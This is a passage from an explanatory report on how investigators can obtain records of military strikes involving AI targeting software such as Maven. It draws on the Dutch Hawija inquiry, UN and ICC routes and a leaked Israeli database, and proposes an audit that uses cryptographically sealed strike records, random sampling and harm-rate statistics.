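Inspectors also face limits on what they may publish. The Lead Inspector General's *Operation Southern Spear* (2026), a quarterly report to Congress on the campaign, lists at least 19 boats hit and 56 people killed or presumed dead from April to June. The inspectors took these figures from the government's public statements because Southern Command said it could not give them a publicly releasable account of all its strikes. It had given a similar answer when they asked how it chooses between attacking a boat and intercepting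 it, according to the Washington Examiner's *US military's Operation Southern Spear has cost more than $640 million*. The targeting review was still open at the end of June. The attacks have continued, and one killed six people on 30 November, according to Ceder's *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist* (2026).

Outsiders may learn more about software from a second review, which covers how Southern Command and its contractors process surveillance data. Its stated aim is to assess how well the process works, which could include how often analysts or algorithms misread drone footage.

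### What the Dutch could learn about their own strike

On the night of 2–3 June 2015, Dutch F-16s in the US-led coalition bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija. Explosives stored there blew up and destroyed much of the surrounding area. The next morning, the Dutch detachment commander ticked "no" to suspected civilian casualties on a form because he had seen no "hard evidence", according to Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike* (2025). The public learned that the aircraft were Dutch only in October 2019, when the Dutch news organisations NOS and NRC reported it. The defence minister then confirmed that about 70 civilians had died and admitted that parliament had received false information in 2015.

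The Dutch parliament voted unanimously in May 2020 for an independent inquiry, and the government set up a commission led by Winnie Sorgdrager, a former justice minister. The Ministry of Defence received the commission's report on 27 January 2025 (Netherlands Ministry of Defence, 2025). The inquiry took four years, partly because the commission's staff needed security clearances and a secure office before they could read secret files.

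The commission found that the Dutch carried out the attack with no intelligence of their own and no way to verify what the Americans told them. The United States and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) developed the targets and passed them to other countries' air forces. The Dutch could still have asked better questions, and PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, highlights the finding that they could and should have known that the area was populated, including by many displaced people.

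Access to American records did not improve much after the strike. The United States gave the Dutch an uncensored copy of its first casualty assessment in June 2015, but only a partly censored summary of its full investigation in January 2016. The version released in response to Meindertsma's lawsuit had a longer summary and 24 annexes, though these were also partly censored. Meindertsma, a journalist, had therefore obtained more of the main investigation than the Dutch, who had dropped the bombs. The commission needed more than a year to arrange talks with American officials, and Central Command cancelled a planned visit at the last moment. The command's targeting experts eventually spoke to the commission by video link.

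The commission also had trouble getting information from its own government. The defence and foreign ministries kept incomplete archives, and the former defence minister's emails and messages no longer existed. Some witnesses supplied documents that the defence ministry had failed to provide. Interviews were voluntary, several people could not remember important moments, and some accounts contradicted each other. Dutch military intelligence refused one request because it considered all the commission's questions answered, but the commission disagreed.

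Two months after the report appeared, the ministry found a video that it had told the commission no longer existed. A Dutch F-16 had filmed Hawija the morning after the attack, and the footage showed that the blast had destroyed the industrial area and badly damaged the homes around it. The Netherlands Ministry of Defence's *Bestrijding internationaal terrorisme* (2026), a letter to parliament, summarises an independent investigation into the error. Copies had been in the archives of two air bases throughout the commission's inquiry. The investigators found no sign that anyone had hidden them deliberately, and blamed misunderstandings, staff changes and confused terminology. The commission had received a compilation containing parts of the footage, but nobody had told it what they were.

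The Sorgdrager commission reopened its inquiry and delivered an addendum in January 2026. It found that the minister and senior officials had watched the compilation six days after the attack, when it should have been clear that civilian deaths were extremely likely. It also concluded that the ministry had unacceptably obstructed parliament's oversight.

An inquiry in an allied country can still be worth pursuing, because the ally may hold copies of American records and face stronger political pressure to release them. Dutch rules have also improved: parliament must now be told within a week if the ministry opens an internal investigation into suspected civilian casualties, and Airwars reports that since December 2024 outsiders have been able to submit allegations to the ministry through an online portal. But an ally can't release information it never received, and a country given a target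 from a Maven list may get the coordinates and a summary of the intelligence without learning that software flagged the site.

### International bodies

UN special rapporteurs are unpaid independent experts whom the Human Rights Council appoints to examine a subject or country. They can write to governments and publish their findings, but they need an invitation to make an official visit. Ben Emmerson, then the rapporteur on counterterrorism, visited Pakistan in 2013, where officials told him that drone strikes had killed at least 400 civilians. Days after he published the figure, Pakistan's defence ministry put the toll at 67 since 2008. The shorter period explains part of the difference, but the episode also shows why one government's statement cannot serve as an independent check on another's.

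In 2014 Emmerson listed 30 strikes with enough evidence of civilian harm to require a public explanation. The United States released totals in 2016, but they did not include the information he had sought about individual strikes.

UN commissions of inquiry have more staff and can spend years collecting testimony, but they cannot make a state release its records or admit investigators. They usually have to work from the outside, as the UN mission did when it concluded that the Minab school had been the intended point of impact. Their findings can be persuasive about what happened on the ground but are much weaker on what a commander knew.

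The International Criminal Court can go further in a few places. It tries individuals for crimes such as deliberate attacks on civilians, and its member states have a legal duty to cooperate. It has jurisdiction over crimes committed on a member's territory or by a member's nationals, and the UN Security Council can refer other situations to it. Afghanistan and Palestine are members. The United States, Israel, Iran, Iraq, Syria, Yemen, Somalia and Pakistan are not, so most of the strikes in this dispute are outside the court's jurisdiction unless a member's forces carried them out. Even a member can resist handing over national security information, and it needs an ally's consent to share secrets the ally provided in confidence. The Netherlands, for example, would have needed American consent to give the court targeting files that the United States had shared on those terms.

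The United States has also made it riskier to cooperate with international investigators. In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions over the International Criminal Court's investigations of Americans and Israelis, and his administration later sanctioned the court's prosecutor and several judges. In July 2025 it sanctioned Francesca Albanese, the UN special rapporteur on the occupied Palestinian territories. Such sanctions can freeze assets and forbid Americans to provide services to the people named, so an American researcher should get legal advice before sending them evidence.

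The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) may learn more than any of these bodies, because it works on both sides of a conflict and raises suspected violations directly with the forces involved. It keeps those conversations confidential to preserve its access, and the International Criminal Court's rules protect ICRC staff from having to testify. An investigator can suggest that a family contact the ICRC, especially about a missing relative, but is unlikely to see its files.

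### The leaked Israeli database

Some of the most informative records have come from leaks. The Drone Papers are the best-known American example. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported figures from a secret Israeli military intelligence database that listed more than 47,000 people as members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. By May 2025 the database recorded about 8,900 of them as dead or probably dead.

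Gaza's Health Ministry had by then counted about 53,000 deaths. The 8,900 fighters whom Israeli intelligence could name made up about 17% of that total. The remaining 83% is the widely quoted civilian share, which is an estimate because the database did not classify all the dead.

The true share of fighters could be higher, because soldiers may have killed fighters without identifying them, and people who joined an armed group during the war may not have been on the list. Israeli officials had publicly claimed about 20,000 dead fighters, which would be 38% of the ministry's count. For fighters to make up half of the dead, the database would have to have missed about 17,600 of them, or two for every one it recorded.

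The share could also be lower. If the ministry was still missing 35% of violent deaths, as the Gaza survey found for an earlier date, the total would be about 81,500, and 8,900 would be 11% of that. Some of the people on the list may also have been wrongly identified as members, as happened with Lavender. The survey's surplus of 16,300 dead men, a rough guide to the number of fighters, is about 22% of its estimated violent deaths. Neither calculation supports a claim that most of the dead were fighters.

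When +972 and Local Call asked for comment, the army did not dispute the database's existence or its figures. It later told the Guardian that the article's figures were incorrect and did not reflect the data in its systems, but it did not say which figures were wrong or give others. A total of named fighters, with its date, would have been a more useful answer, and the army could have given it without exposing an intelligence source.

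Journalists can publish leaked records, but outsiders still can't inspect the whole database, see how analysts confirmed a death or learn what the source left out. Sources also risk prison. In 2021 an American court sentenced Daniel Hale, a former intelligence analyst, to 45 months for leaking documents about the drone programme.

### What software adds to the problem

Central Command did not cite the US exemption for trade secrets and confidential commercial information over Hawija, but it probably would if the request concerned Maven. A 2019 Supreme Court ruling made this exemption easier to use. If a company normally keeps information private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy, it no longer has to show that disclosure would substantially harm its competitive position. A company can also object before an agency releases its information, and can sue to stop the release.

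This argument is strongest for source code and the internal workings of a model. It is weaker for the records the system produced on a particular night, such as the label it put on a building, its confidence score and the time an officer approved the target. Because the Pentagon owns the data in Maven, a requester can argue that these are government records wherever the contractor stores them. The military may still classify them, but the contractor's commercial interests would no longer be the reason for withholding them.

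Models also change, sometimes overnight, as Maven's did in Ukraine, so a request needs to cover the model's version, its settings, the date of its last update and the test results. Even if the military kept the old version, the Freedom of Information Act would not oblige it to run the model again on the original image, though an inspector general could ask it to.

A court cannot order the release of a log that nobody kept, but a lawsuit can help establish that the log is missing, because an agency that says it found nothing usually has to describe its search in a sworn statement. Such a statement would be better evidence than the unsworn reply Airwars received about al-Qaim. If it showed that Maven never recorded which targets it had proposed, it would also undermine any official claim to have measured the software's effect on civilian harm.

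### Which route to try first

An investigator should start with the routes that are cheap and depend on records that may soon disappear:

1. **Save what is public and ask officials to preserve the rest.** The investigator should collect every official statement about the strike and the software, then write to the command and name the video, strike log and software logs that it should keep. The letter may not bind the command, but it makes a later loss harder to excuse.
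2. **Submit the allegation.** A report with a date, coordinates and victims' names should make the military open a file, which the investigator can later request. If an ally might have carried out the strike, the investigator should send it the same report.
3. **File narrow requests in the same week.** Separate requests for the casualty assessment, the strike log entry and the software's output prevent the most secret record from delaying the others. They should describe each record by its contents as well as its title. According to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, one member complained that the defence minister had denied the existence of a final American report on Hawija, then explained that there was a final report but not a "closure report". If the deadline passes, the requester can consider a lawsuit.
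4. **Take specific questions to legislators and the inspector general.** "Did Maven propose this target?" is a question that officials with access to secret files can answer publicly with one word. A general request for more transparency lets them choose what to discuss.
5. **Approach international bodies when national routes stall.** A letter to a UN rapporteur costs little and puts the case on record. The International Criminal Court is worth approaching only if it has jurisdiction and the evidence points to a crime by particular people.

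Government records can leak at any time. The records already collected make a leak much easier to check, since a genuine strike log should match the dates, coordinates and damage that investigators have established independently.

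## Designing an audit that protects military secrets

An audit could estimate how often strikes harm civilians without making the military's files public. Lawsuits, inquiries and leaks can't provide that estimate because they mostly bring out files on strikes that already looked suspicious. For the audit, the military would record the same facts about every strike and seal each record so that nobody could change it unnoticed. Independent auditors with security clearances would then investigate a random sample of the strikes and publish the results.

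### A minimum record for every strike

The record has to be short enough for staff to keep during a war but full enough for a stranger to reconstruct the decision.

| Field | Entry | What auditors could test |
|---|---|---|
| Time and place | Time of impact and coordinates | Whether the strike matches an outside report |
| Weapon | Type, number and firing unit | Whether fragments and stock records agree |
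| Use of AI | None, unknown, or every step in which AI took part, such as detecting, identifying or ranking the target | Whether harm varies with AI's role |
| Software | Version and settings of each model | Whether errors rose after an update |
| Data | Each source, with the dates of collection and last check | Whether anyone relied on stale information |
| Confidence | The score on the screen, with any warnings | Whether detections scored at 90% were right 90% of the time |
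| Approval | Who approved the strike, and how long they took | Whether the review could have caught a mistake |
| Harm assessment | Finding, evidence and date, added later | Whether staff looked for casualties |

An entry in the AI field would have shown whether AI was used in the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, which Central Command said it had no way of knowing. The field must allow "unknown", or staff who aren't sure will enter "none".

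The data field needs two dates because a fairly recent image can be paired with an outdated database entry, as may have happened at Minab. Human Rights Watch warns that faulty inferences can be invisible to the person using the software and in later reports. Auditors therefore have to be able to trace the data behind what appeared on the screen, because a log of the screen alone would not expose such a fault.

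Staff should keep the same record for targets they reject. Otherwise auditors can't calculate how often reviewers reject targets or identify cases where a software warning prevented a bad attack.

The military also has to define a strike before anyone counts. Foreign Policy In Focus reports 13,500 US strikes in Iran, and Admiral Cooper put the number of munitions at 13,629. The figures are so close that the "strikes" may be individual weapons or aim points. If ten missiles hit one compound and one of them kills a family, the harm rate is 100% if the whole attack counts as one strike and 10% if each missile counts separately.

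Auditors could count how often each cause of harm occurs if every assessment used the same list of causes. *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation*, by CNA, a non-profit that does research for the US Navy, offers a starting point with its list of 12 "pathways" to harm. CNA analysed more than 2,000 incidents from 20 years of military operations and found that each involved at least one of these pathways. In one, operators following a dangerous vehicle lose it and mistakenly follow a civilian one.

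### Sealing the records

Cryptographic commitment lets the military prove later that it has not changed a record, without showing the record to anyone now. A computer adds a long random number to the record and runs both through a hash function, the kind of calculation that investigators use to protect a video file. A common hash function produces a 64-character fingerprint. The military gives the fingerprint to an outside body or publishes it, and keeps the record and the random number secret.

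If auditors later ask for the record, the military hands over both, and the auditors repeat the calculation to check that the fingerprint still matches.

The random number prevents an adversary from guessing what a record contains. Suppose a record contained only a place, a time and a weapon, and an adversary knew that the strike had hit one of 1,000 sites on a certain day. With 1,440 minutes in the day and 20 possible weapons, there would be 28.8 million possible records. An ordinary computer could calculate all their fingerprints in under a minute and look for the match. Adding a random number of 256 bits makes that search impossible in practice. The military can also seal each field separately, so it can reveal how AI was involved without revealing the coordinates.

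The number of published fingerprints could reveal how many strikes took place on a given day. To hide that number, the computer can combine the fingerprints in pairs, hash each pair, and repeat until only one is left. Publishing this last fingerprint commits the military to every record that went into it. To prove that a particular strike was among 1,000 sealed that day, the military would need to reveal only ten other fingerprints, one for each round of pairing.

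The military should deposit a sealed record of its decision within hours of the strike, because staff can change the record without leaving a trace until then. It should add the harm assessment later, also sealed, without altering the original.

Sealing a record prevents officials from rewriting it once a journalist starts asking about it. If they destroyed the record, its fingerprint would remain, and auditors should treat a fingerprint without a record as a failure. But a matching fingerprint doesn't prove that a record is true or that the log is complete. If the Minab record had described the school as a military building, sealing would have preserved the mistake. If nobody had recorded the strike, auditors would have no fingerprint to alert them to the missing record.

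In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed such seals for arms control. States would seal the records of each engagement so that they could later prove to inspectors that a person had decided to fire. CNA describes a more practical project from 2023, the Human Security Information System, led by USAID, the US aid agency that has since closed. It would have stored reports of hospitals, aid offices and other protected sites on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter. The ledger would not have recorded strikes, but a military that had received a hospital's location this way could hardly have claimed later that nobody had reported it.

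### Looking for missing strikes

Auditors can test whether the log is complete by comparing it with lists that outsiders compiled. The military must not see these lists before it seals the log. Suppose monitors submit 200 well-documented strikes and the auditors find 180 of them in the log. Of the 20 missing strikes, 12 turn out to be Israeli. The log then contains 180 of the 188 American strikes on the monitors' list, or 96%, and the military has to explain the other eight.

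Some matches will be coincidences, as Khan and Gopal's 600-metre limit showed. Auditors can estimate how many by shifting every date on the monitors' list by a week and searching again. If 15 strikes still "match", the matching rules are too loose.

Outside groups mostly list strikes that hurt somebody, the ones a military has most reason to leave out. To find unrecorded strikes in unpopulated areas, auditors can check weapons stocks, since every missile that left a depot and did not return should appear in a strike record or a loss report. Capture–recapture could then estimate how many strikes are missing from all the lists. The law that sets up the audit should also cover the CIA, or the government could keep a strike out of the log by assigning it to the agency.

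### What 300 strikes can show

The auditors should wait until the military has sealed the records, then choose their sample using a random number that neither side controls. Colorado officials roll dice in public to choose ballots for election audits, and the same method would work here. The rolls would help select record numbers, which mean nothing to the public.

Suppose the auditors draw 300 of the 13,500 strikes in Iran and find no civilian harm. The true harm rate could still be above zero. If *p* is the share of all strikes that killed or injured a civilian, the chance of drawing 300 harmless ones is:

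(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

When *p* is 1%, this chance is about 5%. The auditors can therefore rule out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but up to 135 strikes could still have harmed civilians.

This assumes that reviewers recognise harm whenever it occurred. If they miss half of the harmful strikes, the limit doubles to 2%, or 270 strikes. For a sample with no harm found, a good approximation is:

Highest plausible harm rate ≈ 3 ÷ (strikes sampled × share of harmful strikes that reviewers detect)

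Assessments based on aerial video missed casualties in 19 of the 21 Afghan cases that the RAND review cites. Reviewers who missed casualties at the same rate could check 300 strikes and find no civilian harm, even if 10% of the campaign's strikes, or about 1,400, had harmed civilians. An audit that relied only on the military's own video would therefore be nearly worthless for strikes on buildings.

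Auditors can estimate how much harm their reviewers miss by adding test cases to the files under review, using strikes that outside investigators have already shown to be harmful. If reviewers find the harm in 20 of 40 test cases, their estimated detection rate is 50%. The true rate may be lower because well-documented cases are probably easier to recognise. A strike as famous as Minab would be useless for the test.

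If the auditors found civilian harm in six of the 300 strikes, for example, they would estimate that 2% of all strikes, or 270, harmed civilians, with a 95% interval of about 120 to 580 strikes. To support a claim that fewer than one strike in 1,000 harms civilians, they would have to examine about 2,700 strikes and find no harm in any of them.

Auditors can use their time better by sampling more heavily where harm is likely. Suppose that of 13,500 strikes, 3,500 hit built-up areas and 10,000 hit open country or isolated bases. The auditors review 200 strikes from the built-up areas and find 20 harmful (10%), and review 100 of the others and find one (1%). Applying each rate to its own group gives an estimated 350 and 100 harmful strikes, or 3.3% of the total. Dividing the 21 harmful strikes by the 300 reviewed would give 7%, which is too high because built-up areas are overrepresented in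 the sample.

For each strike, the auditors would need witnesses, hospital records or new satellite images as well as the military file. Asking about a place could reveal that it is in the sample, so the auditors could give local researchers a longer list that includes other damaged sites. In a country that refuses entry, they may have to rely on telephone interviews and images, and the planted cases would show how much this weakens the audit.

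### Comparing strikes with and without AI

A sample of 300 is usually too small to show whether AI changes the harm rate. Auditors would need about 1,140 strikes with AI and as many without it to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a harm rate of 2% from one of 4%. They would need only about 200 of each to distinguish 10% from 20%. It therefore makes sense to focus the comparison on strikes in towns, where harm is more common.

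Before drawing the sample, the auditors should group strikes by urgency, surroundings and type of target, then select strikes with and without AI from every group. Suppose 30% of all strikes hit buildings in towns, and the harm rate for these is 12% with AI and 15% without. For all other strikes, it is 2% either way. Applying the same 30:70 mix to both sets of rates gives overall harm rates of 5.0% with AI and 5.9% without. This keeps the comparison from depending on which strikes the staff chose to use AI for, to the extent that the groups capture the differences between strikes.

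A clerk should remove every mention of AI from the reviewers' files so that they don't know which strikes used it. Other auditors should check the field that records AI use against the software's own logs. If staff had marked many AI-enabled strikes as "none", strikes with and without AI would look more alike than they are.

An experiment could provide stronger evidence. The military could keep its current checks for all planned targets and randomly choose half of them for an extra check, such as a second analyst or an automatic comparison with public maps. It could then compare how many strikes staff cancelled in each half, and how many of the remaining strikes in each half harmed civilians.

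### What to publish

| Public | For auditors only |
|---|---|
| Definitions, sampling method and number of strikes | Full records, video and the random numbers behind the seals |
| Harm rate, its margin of error and the number of unresolved cases | Intelligence sources and intercepted messages |
| Harm rates by AI's role and broad type of target | Confidence scores and cut-offs |
| Results of the planted cases and the search for missing strikes | Names of staff and witnesses |
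| Date, place, toll, cause and AI's role for each harmful strike | Details of operations still under way |

If a category contains very few strikes, publishing its harm rate could identify one of them, so auditors should merge small categories. They can also delay publishing the list of harmful strikes until an operation is over.

Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* proposes that Congress make the Pentagon disclose which algorithms were involved whenever civilians are harmed, even if the software only supported a human decision. This would be a large improvement for the families, but without figures for all strikes it could mislead everyone else. Suppose Maven supported 95% of 13,500 strikes, including 30 of the 40 that harmed civilians. Most of the harmful strikes would have involved Maven, but the harm rate would be about 0.2% with it and 1.5% without it.

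Publishing the locations of strikes and the weapons used also helps teams find and clear unexploded munitions, according to *Leveraging Data to Reduce Civilian Harm during Military Operations in Populated Areas*, a 2025 report by Morais Figueiredo and Lewis for the UN's disarmament research institute.

### Proposals in Congress and at the UN

In June 2026, U.S. Senator Mark Kelly introduced a bill that contains several pieces of this design, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. It would require the Pentagon's AI systems to keep records of target selection data, decision logic and operators' actions, but only "to the maximum extent practicable". It would also create a repository of incidents, modelled on aviation safety reporting. The repository would include near misses and cases in which AI selected a target against the commander's intent, even if nobody attacked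 it. Congress would receive classified briefings on the trends twice a year, but the bill does not require a public summary.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, a bill introduced in the Senate, classifies AI that recommends targets for lethal attacks as "high-consequence". Before forces could use such a system, a senior official would have to confirm that it keeps logs good enough for an investigation.

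Just Security's July survey of the Senate bills found that they give little guidance on what information staff must keep to reconstruct a decision. None systematically requires civilian harm assessments specific to AI, and none covers reviews after a strike. An incident repository, like official casualty counts, contains only what somebody reports. Staff might never have reported the Barisha attack, for example, because Maven apparently worked as intended.

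The annual defense bill is the most likely way for any of this to become law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate committee's version includes record-keeping and an incident repository. The House version would have the Pentagon update its own policy and would give it more discretion. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes House language that clearly covers decision support, including AI that helps develop targets, choose weapons or recommend attacks.

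The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) lists the two versions as H.R. 8800 and S. 4784. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026) compared the bill the full House had passed with the Senate committee's text. Neither version had become law by early December.

In its recommendations for the UN's informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva in June 2026, Human Rights Watch calls for an immediate moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions. States would have to meet several conditions before lifting it, including meaningful human control and systems whose outputs people can trace. A moratorium would prevent harm that an audit can only discover afterwards, but militaries that have built campaigns around this software are unlikely to accept one. Human Rights Watch also wants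 states to agree on good practice for auditing and for reviews after an attack, which could include the sealed records and random samples described here.

By October 2025, 88 states, including the United States, had committed to collecting and publishing data on harm to civilians, such as damage to water and health care services. They did so by endorsing a 2022 political declaration on explosive weapons in populated areas, which Morais Figueiredo and Lewis examine. The declaration is not legally binding and does not deal specifically with AI, but it applies to a bomb whether or not software helped choose the target.

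The harm-tracking system that Morais Figueiredo and Lewis describe is internal to the military, so it would still need an outside check. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, calls for records that support independent review, "not just internal record keeping".

### Objections

A complete file on every strike would be valuable to foreign spies, and military officials could object to an audit for that reason. But much of the information is already on military networks, and the auditors could read it there. The Dutch commission on Hawija worked with secret files in a secure office. In the proposed audit, only fingerprints and approved findings would leave the building. Covert operations are harder to accommodate because even acknowledging a strike may reveal a secret. The auditors could include these strikes in the totals and withhold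 the individual entries, but the victims' families would then learn nothing.

Adversaries could also try to exploit the audit by inventing deaths, marking military vehicles with a red cross or feeding false data to the software. Just Security argues that an enemy's crimes do not cancel the duty to protect civilians. Random selection helps because an armed group can't choose which strikes the auditors investigate. The group also couldn't learn how to fool the software from a published harm rate, as long as the software's cut-offs stayed secret.

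The risk is greater under Foreign Policy In Focus's proposed rule, which would suspend an AI system in comparable missions after credible evidence of grave civilian harm. An armed group that could get a system suspended by producing such evidence would have a reason to fake it or to put civilians in danger. Requiring auditors to confirm the harm first would reduce that incentive, but the system would stay in use while they worked.

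The military might also manipulate the results. Commanders could lower the harm rate without protecting anyone by recording one attack as ten strikes, so the definitions have to be fixed in advance.

Recording strikes should take little staff time, even in a campaign that hits 1,000 targets in a day, because software can fill in most of the record automatically. If staff needed one extra minute per strike, the 13,500 strikes in the 38-day campaign would take 225 hours, or about six hours a day across the whole command. Investigating 300 strikes for 40 hours each would occupy about seven people for a year, fewer than Central Command's civilian harm team had before the cuts. The main expense would be a system to hold the records, and the Army has already stopped funding the shared platform for civilian harm data.

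In an emergency, such as a strike to rescue troops under fire, staff could complete the record afterwards and mark it as late. Lack of time is a weaker excuse in a planned campaign. Human Rights Watch argues that a military that chooses to speed up its attacks with AI can't use lack of time to justify skipping precautions. The same reasoning applies to recording those precautions.

The auditors' independence is harder to guarantee, because the government they are checking grants their security clearances and can revoke them. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others. The Senate committee wants the Pentagon's operational testing office to check AI systems, but Liang reports that the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

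Congress could reduce the danger by assigning the audit to its own watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, which already employs people with clearances. Congress could also add statisticians and experienced casualty investigators, bar anyone with a financial interest in the software, and guarantee the budget for several years. The military could ask the auditors to remove a secret from their report but should not be able to change any of the figures.

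The auditors should also publish how many files the military refused to show them. If it withheld 15 of the 300 and the other 285 showed no harm, the harm rate in the sample could be anything from zero to 5%.
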